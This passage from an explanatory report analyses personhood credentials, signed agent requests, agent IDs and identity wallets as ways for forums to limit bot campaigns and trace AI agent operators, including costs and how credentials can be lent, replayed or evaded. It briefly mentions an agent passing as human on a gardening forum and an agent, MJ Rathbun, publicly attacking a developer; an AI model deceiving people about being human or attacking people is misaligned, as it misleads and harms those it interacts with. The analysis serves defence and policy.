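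World also sells a check for Zoom calls that ties the credential to a face. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that the system compares the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the caller's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. A text forum has no video, so it could only check the selfie against the photograph. That would confirm that the right person was holding the phone, but not who wrote the comments afterward.

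### What a thousand accounts would cost

Suppose a campaign wants 1,000 accounts on a large forum. New Reddit accounts sell for about 9 cents each. Assume a passkey check takes ten seconds and people will rent out a personhood credential for $20, an invented price.

| What the forum requires | Campaign with 1,000 accounts | One person with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90 | 9 cents |
| A passkey check for each account | $90 and about three hours of one person's time | 9 cents and ten seconds |
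| One account per personhood credential | About $20,000 and 1,000 willing people | The operator's own credential, at no extra cost |

The difference grows once moderators start banning accounts. If they ban 100 a month, replacing them costs the campaign $9 a month without credentials. With credentials, it costs $2,000 a month, and the campaign has to find another 100 people each time. If the forum accepts four issuers, the campaign needs only 250 people at the start, provided each has enrolled with all four.

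The limit does very little against small campaigns. Forty false residents opposing a bus lane would cost $800, which an organised group could easily afford. Nor does the limit stop a single agent. The hobbyist behind "Claire", the agent in the gardening forum, could enrol once, open one account and leave the agent to post. Members would then see advice about tomato blight from an account verified as human, and might trust Claire more.

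Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand their one verified dating profile to an AI that deceives people, but they argue that the scam is less likely to work with one profile than with many. This is a good reply for scams and campaigns that depend on many accounts, but a weak one for cases like MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which needed only one.

### Lending, selling and stealing credentials

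Cryptography can stop people from forging a credential, but not from lending one. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could appear, in which people verify accounts and then hand them to bots, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. They expect this mainly on sites that let people use the same credential without limit. If a site sets a limit, each lender can supply only a few accounts.

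Lenders also risk being banned along with the account. That risk deters people who use the forum, but most people have never visited any given gardening forum and would lose nothing by lending their place on it. A large social network is better protected because more potential lenders have accounts there that they want to keep.

The designers' main remedy is to make credentials expire or to check regularly that the original holder still has them. A selfie check such as World's would make it harder to sell a credential outright, since the buyer would need new selfies from the seller, but it would not stop a seller who agreed to keep providing them.

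If people can quickly cancel and replace a stolen credential, thieves have less reason to steal it. But if replacement is too easy, a dishonest person could report a credential lost and end up with two that work.

A forum can't tell from any of this whether someone has passed a verified account to an agent after signing up. Adler and colleagues say that sites wanting to prevent this would still have to look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. Personhood credentials therefore reduce a forum's need for detection but don't eliminate it.

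### Signed requests from agents

An agent credential is a cryptographic proof that a request or message comes from a particular registered agent or operator. The best-developed version is Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that engineers are writing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier is at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, and Major is at Google.

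The agent signs each request and includes a web address where the agent service's provider publishes the public key for checking the signature. The forum can then log, slow down or block requests that carry that address, as websites already do with network addresses.

A website can't tell from a valid signature who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. The signature on a request from ChatGPT Agent, for example, identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer who gave the instructions. An operator with a private web address can abandon it after a complaint and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

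The signature also need not cover what the agent wrote. In its minimal form, it covers the website's address and the agent's, so anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different comment on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft makes this optional because most automated requests only read pages. A forum that wants evidence of who posted a comment should require a signed digest.

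Stolen keys are another weakness. The owner can remove a compromised key from the published list, but each website keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list.

Meunier and Major warn websites that a missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a human, a bot or someone evading a rule, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. Adler and colleagues, however, argue that if honest operators can easily prove that a trustworthy person is behind their agent, people will suspect agents that offer no proof. That could work in a marketplace where accounts openly present themselves as agents and nearly all honest ones carry a credential. In a human forum, a missing credential, like a missing label, is much weaker evidence because most accounts belong to people.

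### Agent IDs and identity wallets

A signed request can show which service an agent came from, but one service may run thousands of agents for different people. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the company running the system and any earlier incidents. If an agent started fifty others to run an influence campaign, their IDs could link them to the original agent.

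The ID is useful only if a forum can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an ID on its way to the forum, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against much of this. But the forum must also trust the company that wrote the ID, because a company can sign false information. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now and would still let agents without IDs use online services, perhaps at a slower rate where money is involved.

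Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to the operator's verified legal identity. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without displaying a name. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and release it only to authorised parties, for instance when someone takes legal action. This would suit operators who have good reasons to stay pseudonymous, provided they trust the intermediary.

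Personhood credentials could offer a weaker but more private link. An agent could prove that a real person had authorised it without revealing who. If forty agents carried proofs based on the same credential, a forum could also see that they had one operator. However, Adler and colleagues note that a victim who wants to sue needs an identifiable person, and a personhood credential alone can't identify anyone.

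The European Commission suggests another method in a footnote to its Guidelines on Article 50. The EU's Digital Identity Wallets, and its proposed Business Wallets for companies, could hold electronic records that verify an agent's identity and permissions. This would give agents a practical way to follow the Guidelines' rule that they name the person they represent. A business could show that an agent belonged to it, and a stranger couldn't copy the claim. But the footnote doesn't explain how a forum would request the record or what members would see, and the Guidelines expect verifiable identification only "to the extent feasible".

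### Tracing an operator after harm

A forum that accepted all of these proofs could learn quite different things from them:

| Proof | What a valid one shows | What the forum could do after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked a device | Block the account |
| Personhood credential | A unique human enrolled with an issuer | Keep that person from returning, without learning their name |
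| Signed request | A holder of the key published at a certain address signed it | Block the address or contact whoever runs it |
| Agent ID with identity binding | Which agent acted, and that someone has checked who its operator is | Ask whoever holds the operator's identity to act or release it |
| Wallet record | What the record states about the agent and whom it represents | Contact the person or company named |

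Some of this information could be available before anything goes wrong. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from May, describes a public file that would list an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A moderator could check this file before deciding whether to let an unfamiliar agent post, but the agent's operator writes it and may not be truthful.

If MJ Rathbun had signed its requests to GitHub, the signature could have stayed the same even when the operator switched between model companies, because the agent software sends the requests, not the model. GitHub could have recorded the web address with each comment. If a company ran that address, Shambaugh or GitHub could have sent the company the time and text of the attack, and it could have looked for the customer in its records. If the operator ran the address alone under a false name, the address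 might not have been enough to identify them.

With identity binding, Shambaugh could have complained to the intermediary on the day of the attack instead of publicly asking the operator to come forward. The intermediary could have told the operator to stop the agent. If Shambaugh had sued, a court could have ordered the intermediary to release the operator's name.

All this assumes that the operator had registered beforehand. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous could have left the requests unsigned. GitHub could require a credential from every agent, but an agent that passed for human would ignore the rule. To prevent that, a site would have to ask every account for either an agent credential or a personhood credential. Even then, the operator could present their own personhood credential and let the agent use the account.

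### Privacy, exclusion and power

A personhood credential would let people who are wrongly accused of being bots, such as the Reddit user Campbell, answer the accusation without revealing their names. It would show that the account belonged to a human, though not whether that person had used AI to write a comment.

People may reasonably doubt that the credentials will keep them anonymous. The designers reply that the mathematics prevents the issuer and websites from linking a person's pseudonyms, even if they work together. This is a strong answer for the credential itself, and Adler and colleagues claim no more than that. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending that they need to renew a credential. People may also stop speaking freely if they merely believe that someone can trace them.

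The answer is weaker for enrolment, when the issuer meets the person and may collect sensitive data. Most of the official action against World concerns this stage. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete biometric data because they had used its cryptocurrency to induce people to consent, Torpey reports. In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission ordered the company to stop, also because of token payments. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024. World says that users now keep their own images on their phones. An issuer that relied on existing government documents would need no iris scans, though it would depend more on the state. British Columbia's government already issues a similar credential.

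*The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that an authoritarian regime controlling Orbs could gain a way to track people across borders, and that adversaries could acquire World IDs covertly. The second warning applies to any personhood credential. A government that wanted a thousand convincing accounts could pay or pressure a thousand of its citizens for their credentials, and a government that issues credentials might be able to create them for people who don't exist.

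Exclusion is harder to solve with better cryptography. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to enrol, and older people may find repeated checks difficult. Adler and colleagues recommend having several kinds of issuer, letting people recover lost credentials, and using credentials for extra features instead of basic access. But they concede that readers may discount people who choose not to verify, so people could gradually come to need an optional badge to be believed. A hostile government could also silence critics by denying them credentials.

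Issuers would gain power over who can take part and which sites can use their service. Large platforms would also gain power because they choose which issuers to accept, and an unfair ban does more harm when the banned person can't evade it. The designers suggest audits, open-source software and competition between issuers. However, each additional issuer that a forum accepts raises the number of accounts each person can open.

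Altman also has a conflict of interest, because he runs a company whose products make it harder to recognise humans online and co-founded another that sells proof of being human. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses Altman's role in both companies and states that it doesn't endorse World ID. These interests don't make the paper's technical arguments wrong, but they are a good reason for a forum to accept other issuers as well.

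### How many people and agents have credentials

World is by far the largest of these systems. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* put the total at 10 million in January 2025, and Axios put it at about 17.9 million in April 2026. Average growth therefore slowed from roughly 670,000 people a month to 530,000. Even if everyone with a World ID visited Reddit every day, they would make up at most 15% of its daily users. A forum that required World ID today would exclude most of its members until they verified themselves at an Orb.

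The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that the company is now winding down growth based on token rewards and turning to paid verification for businesses, apps and agents. This moves away from the token payments that regulators objected to, but it also removes a reason for people to enrol.

Business customers have been slow to commit. World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026, but some of the financial firms listed as its first partners, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's token. World launched tools for banks at the same time, but nobody named a bank as a customer. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, had told staff about layoffs in June.

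Verification for agents is newer still. In April, the software companies Okta and Vercel were working with World on tools to confirm that a real person had approved certain actions by an AI. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) lists agent verification among the tools launched for banks in October. Approval of a payment is easier to verify than authorship of a forum post, because the person confirms only one action at one moment.

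Infrastructure companies have adopted signed requests before forums have. Cloudflare already checks them, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, so a forum that uses Cloudflare might not need to build its own system. The same explainer gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its main specifications. In September, the main protocol was still a draft described as work in progress.

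The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale. A year later, no one has published a trial of any of these credentials in a human forum. Reddit has the most relevant data, but it doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it has asked for proof, how many passed with a passkey instead of a World ID, or how many turned out to be agents after passing.
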